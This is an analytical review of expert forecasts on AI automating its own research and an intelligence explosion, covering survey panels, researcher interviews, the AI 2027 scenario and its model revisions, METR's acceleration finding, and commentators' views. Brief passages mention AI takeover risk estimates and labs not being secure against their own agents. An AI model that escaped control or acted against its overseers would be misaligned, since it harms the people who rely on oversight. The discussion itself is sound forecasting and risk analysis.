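|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% |
| No condition | 0.3% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% |

The unconditional figures lie about a quarter of the way from the slow figures to the rapid ones. If medians combined like averages, and moderate progress were at least as dangerous as slow progress, the experts would be giving rapid progress at most about a 25% chance. Medians don't combine exactly this way, so this is only a plausibility check. The table also shows how much speed matters to the panel. Forecasters argued that rapid progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

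### LEAP's questions about AI research

In its survey wave of 20 November to 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute sought forecasts about how AI might improve itself through AI research and development, but the results it highlighted are indirect signs of this. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the value of leading AI companies per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. The median expert also expected the capacity of the world's largest data centres to rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030. Both could happen without a strong feedback loop, because investors' expectations also drive them.

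The most relevant question was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% on its hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That is a large miss, although there were only 15 problems in the hardest set, so each one was worth almost seven percentage points.

Other forecasts also proved too slow. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the panel, checked many of them in an October 2026 article, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. One was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a doctoral student several days. The median expert had expected AI to score 75% by 2030, but it reached 94% by September 2026.

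Experts also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The researchers' median date for solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054.

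Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress by more than experts did, and that the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth and employment so far. These errors are good evidence that the panel's dates for AI's abilities are too late. They are weaker evidence about what would follow once AI could do all research, because that hasn't happened yet.

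### Interviews with 25 researchers

Surveys with fixed answers reveal little about why people disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, from August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The others came from nonprofits and elsewhere in industry.

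Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected roughly the same path, in which AI gets better at programming, then takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought generating ideas would be easy and recognising the good ones would be the obstacle.

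The interviewees disagreed about whether this path leads to an explosion. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Computing power was the most common constraint, mentioned in 11 interviews, and data came up in five. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough.

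Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail as models improved. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crank. Sceptics pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate their progress to investors, and some company researchers acknowledged that believers are more likely to join these companies. These explanations are plausible, but none shows which side is right about the technology.

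LEAP seems to contradict this split, because it found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy experts. But the two results can both be true, because only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, so its industry average mostly reflects people elsewhere. The interview study has too few people to measure the size of any difference.

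Several of these researchers said they would watch METR's time horizon for evidence, and one wanted to know when it would reach 40 hours. At the time, the best models could complete tasks of one or two hours. By spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, at most one and a third doublings short of 40.

### Which answers can be compared

The studies define "explosion" differently. Field and colleagues told participants that it meant exponential growth in capabilities that eventually continues without people. This definition requires a lot of autonomy but little speed, since steady exponential growth would satisfy it. AI Impacts asked about a more than tenfold speed-up in progress across all technology, and the pilot asked about a threefold speed-up in AI progress alone.

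| Figure | Date of answers | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (AI Impacts) | Autumn 2023 | Dramatically faster technological progress within two years, once machines can do every task |
| 20% and 8% (METR pilot) | 2025 | AI progress three times as fast for two years before 2029 |
| 23% (LEAP) | Summer 2025 | Share of the panel expected to choose the rapid scenario in 2030 |
| 35% (LEAP experts) | April–May 2026 | AI's impact reaches Level 9 or 10 by 2040 |

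The 2023 respondents and the pilot's experts both gave estimates of 20%, but the respondents' estimate was conditional. They gave a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of machines being able to do every task, and a 10% chance that such machines would be feasible by 2027. Together, these imply about a 2% chance of a speed-up by that route by 2029. The pilot's experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple its pace. The two answers are compatible because AI progress could triple its pace long before machines can do every task.

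The results also depend on who takes part. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. The researchers found seven of the participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and another ten through recommendations and a training programme for AI safety researchers. "Twenty out of 25" therefore can't be read as 80% of AI researchers. The 2023 survey reached a much broader group, but its size doesn't correct for any difference between the 15% who answered and those who didn't.

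All of these answers predate November 2026, when METR reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The interviews and the pilot took place before October 2025, from which METR measured the faster pace. LEAP's latest published answers, from June and July 2026, came after Mythos Preview but before the September result in mathematics. The panel could show how much such evidence changes expert opinion by asking its 2026 questions again in the same words.

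## The AI 2027 scenario and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a single dated story that runs from unreliable AI assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Panels such as LEAP, by contrast, combine many people's answers to separate questions. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander. Members of the group have since graded the story's predictions twice and published four revisions of their own forecasts.

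### From automated coding to superintelligence

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Its early agents can order a meal or add up a month's expenses, though they often fail, while more specialised agents begin to change programming and research. OpenBrain then builds the largest data centres in the world. Training its model Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4 did. During 2027, AI takes over the company's coding, then its research, and finally becomes superintelligent. The story has two endings, a "race" and a more hopeful "slowdown".

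The group now uses these milestones:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work |
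| Superintelligence | AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, but people still decide which ones are worth running. To reach the second milestone, AI also needs "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from results. Once AI matches the best human researcher at this, people no longer limit the pace, and progress depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

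The first two definitions describe a choice that no company is likely to face, so nobody can directly observe when AI reaches either milestone. The scenario's predictions about benchmarks and revenue are much easier to check.

### Why 2027 was not the median

In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to AI 2027 clarifying that, when they published it, 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year for AGI and their medians were somewhat later.

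The mode and median differ because delays can be much longer than speed-ups. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. Lifland's own median for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, was 2030 when the scenario came out.

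A scenario is more specific than either number, so most of it would be wrong if superintelligence arrived in 2027 by a different route. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says people often talked about an AI takeover without working out how it would happen, and the group wanted to fill this gap. The extra detail makes the whole story less likely, but it gives readers more to check as events unfold.

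### Criticism of the timelines model

A computer model of about 300 lines of code supported the story's dates. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the computational physicist titotal objected above all to the model's assumption that METR's time horizon might grow faster than exponentially.

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take five years in total. The time horizon then becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at one second or one hour. If every doubling took six months, starting at one second instead of one hour would delay any given level by almost six years. A forecast that uses the faster curve therefore depends heavily on how quickly doubling times are assumed to shrink, and very little on what AI can do today.

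*The practical value of flawed models*, a forum post defending this kind of forecasting, accepts the criticism of the curve. Lifland replied that he considered the model the least bad one available, and that publishing it let others see and improve on its assumptions. He had already released an updated version, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

The group later defended the curve by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the time horizon must become infinite. This is a reasonable claim about the end point, but it doesn't show that the doublings are already getting shorter or by how much. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group's organisation, acknowledged that disagreement about this can lead to "vastly different predictions".

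### How the predictions fared

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace. They revised this to about 75% in July, after more data arrived.

| Measure | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenBrain's annualised revenue, compared with OpenAI's | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
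| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The score on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark, was 72% when the scenario began and rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The time-horizon forecast was harder to grade because the group had drawn its original graph incorrectly. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a central trajectory from the 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published curve.

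The overall percentage also depends on how the predictions are grouped. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred averaging by category, which gave 58% to 66%. The individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The scenario has takeoff running from January to December 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo pushed this back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly.

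By August the range was 70% to 90%, but some qualitative predictions for mid-2026 had failed. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, as far as the AI Futures Project knew, and AI was less prominent in public opinion surveys than predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain was secure against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then, but the group judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against their own agents.

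Training runs were much smaller than the scenario projected. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Kaplan later disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, less than a fortieth of the scenario's figure for Agent-1. Actual progress relied more on algorithms than the scenario assumed, so a similar date would not mean that the group was right about the cause.

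On the 2025 measures, *AI 2027* was too optimistic about the pace, like the company leaders whose forecasts Todd checked.

### The AI Futures Model and its first revisions

In December 2025 the group replaced its old model with the AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It simulates the growth of compute, human labour and AI labour through three stages: automating coding, automating research taste, and the intelligence explosion. In some simulations superintelligence follows a superhuman AI researcher within months, while in others the explosion stalls and further progress has to wait for more compute.

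The new model forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. The group attributed most of this shift to better modelling rather than new evidence, especially to expecting less help from AI before it can fully automate coding. That assumption soon caused a large error in the opposite direction.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts earlier again in April. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change in his judgement of the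 threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months, assuming a doubling time of four months.

In August the group added two methods that don't use the time horizon. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to the level each author guesses would accompany an automated coder. The other, which they preferred, extrapolates coding uplift, or how much faster engineers work with AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

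| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |

All of these inputs are within the range of evidence the group discussed. METR's trial had suggested an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff survey gave 4. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from comparing that survey with an earlier one, which gave 1.25. The two surveys give only a rough trend, because the earlier figure was a median for staff chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code and the later one was a geometric mean.

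The time horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Since the same people had guessed the inputs to all three, this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent forecasters. The group acknowledged that its existing views might have influenced the guesses. Its overall forecasts for an automated coder were still far apart:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
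|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The group also said explicitly that these dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, a late arrival won't show that the forecasts were wrong.

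### The November 2026 revision

METR's report on Anthropic contradicted the August forecasts within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They combined METR's twofold acceleration with its guess that AI causes about 80% of that acceleration, which on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026 below 4%.

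All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman researcher was the end of 2028, and Lifland gave only a 10% chance that even an automated coder, an earlier milestone, would arrive by June 2027.

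They checked the new forecast with several extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR | February 2027 |

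The research taste method starts from AI's estimated taste today and assumes it keeps improving at the recent rate, without further acceleration, until it matches the best human researcher's. The later date allows for uncertainty about the inputs. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research tasks with checkable answers, which is some direct evidence for the starting point. Tasks without such answers could be harder.

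The group extended the trend in labour uplift that Anthropic's employees report until it reached the level expected of a superhuman researcher. This is the only method that gives 2028. Employees may exaggerate, which would make the date too early, but the group thinks an exponential curve may be too cautious, which would make it too late.

The automation method extrapolates from Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that Claude leads. An S-shaped curve through the figures for February (under 1%) and August (26%) would reach 99% around June 2027. A superhuman researcher would also have to work without supervision, and none of Anthropic's research had reached that level by August, so late 2027 is a plausible extension of the trend. But this estimate is based on only a few months of Claude's ratings of its own contribution.

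Uplift per ECI point is close to the quantity that Cunningham and colleagues had to guess. The group assumes that each point now raises research productivity by more than the last one did, and extends that increase in a straight line. METR estimates a gain of 29 points in a year. Over that many points, an average uplift of 10% per point multiplies productivity by 16, and an average of 20% multiplies it by almost 200. If employees' reports are accurate, the method gives December 2027. If AI provided no meaningful help a year ago, the whole increase happened in twelve months, so the trend is steeper and the date moves to July.

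Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if software progress can sustain itself. Whether it can is the main question in dispute, so the result adds little support for a date in 2027.

### Refitting after a surprise

The earliest date comes from filtering the AI Futures Model. The group kept its existing assumptions but discarded simulations that didn't show a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. When the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median moved later, because the simulations that met both conditions were accelerating less steeply.

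Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is sound and the measurement is right. But if the model gave the measured outcome a probability below 4%, that is a reason to doubt the model, the measurement or both. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. If 4% was a fair estimate beforehand, METR would report 32 real speed-ups and 96 false ones in 1,000 cases, so the chance that this one is real would be only 25%. If the fair estimate was 30%, the chance would be 77%. Anyone who accepts METR's finding therefore has good reason to think the model's original probability was too low, in which case the filtered simulations also come from a flawed model. The group looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

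AI's contribution to research is the measure that changed most and the hardest one to observe. In August the group judged it to be further behind the scenario's schedule than most other measures, but in November the group judged the AI-driven acceleration to be five months ahead. Either AI's contribution rose sharply in a few months or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

*AI 2027* made predictions precise enough to check, which is an advantage over forecasts like Good's or Vinge's. Its authors found that they had predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, and their revised model then predicted slower progress in 2026 than occurred. But the return to 2027 doesn't confirm the original story, because the authors chose the new date to fit evidence they had already seen. Only later observations can test it. If a superhuman researcher hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, and nobody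 has deliberately slowed development, the November forecast will look much worse. The authors themselves call for a pause, so the second condition may not hold.

### Patel and Christiano

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast at almost the same time. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

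Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord had objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research, where companies care whether a method works and not whether it deepens anyone's understanding. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was introduced in 2017. Researchers had already identified its central mechanism, attention, and one AI researcher argues that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that persistently combines known ideas might find many such improvements.

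The argument works for ideas, but it doesn't address the cost of the experiments needed to test them. Patel also still thinks that models are less productive because they can't learn on the job (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen, he put the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had not always expected events to move this quickly, having earlier written "Takeoff speeds", an influential argument for a slow takeoff.

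His other estimates are for different questions. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for an actual takeover. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also sees a 50% chance that things end disastrously, with no one-year limit, if developers go ahead as fast as they can. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

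Patel and the AI Futures Project both cite METR's report as evidence. Two forecasts that change after the same report shouldn't count as separate confirmations of it.

### Forecasters who were not persuaded

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of these changes but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that many people were correcting an earlier failure to take the companies' own statements seriously, and that some are now overreacting.

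Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but by 22 November he thought people were changing their minds too quickly (Tadepalli, 2026, *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*). He points out that METR studied AI research, while the step from a superhuman researcher to AI that beats experts in every field may depend on collecting data outside AI research. Someone who already expected progress to stall at that step has no reason to change their mind because of METR's report.

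He also doubts that AI labour explains most of the acceleration. If researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and METR did not rule out that Anthropic had done so. In one model he uses, having twice the expected computing power for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, which is about 31% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. This is more than the 20% METR leaves for all causes other than AI, but less than the equal share Tadepalli suspects.

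Tadepalli's most useful evidence comes from a survey at OpenAI. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI's median researcher would give up only 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. From this, he estimates that researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast. The comparison with GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, leaves out the help that researchers already had by then, but it covers nearly the same period as METR's acceleration. The main weakness is that OpenAI's researchers may gain less from AI than Anthropic's. Surveys like this could also help to judge the AI Futures Project's milestones, which are defined using a similar hypothetical choice.

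*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with the length of tasks that agents complete inside companies. At 80% success, the original *AI 2027* curve predicts tasks 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. If agents at a company could reliably do one-hour tasks, the curve would predict tasks of about three working weeks. The gap is strong evidence against using benchmark time horizons to predict success on ordinary, poorly specified work. It is weaker evidence against an acceleration of research, because agents can also save researchers a lot of time by doing many short tasks quickly.

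Ege Erdil, whose group estimated the returns to research in computer chess, debated Kokotajlo in late November. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both consider the risk large enough to need serious planning, so they disagree less about what to do now than about what will happen.
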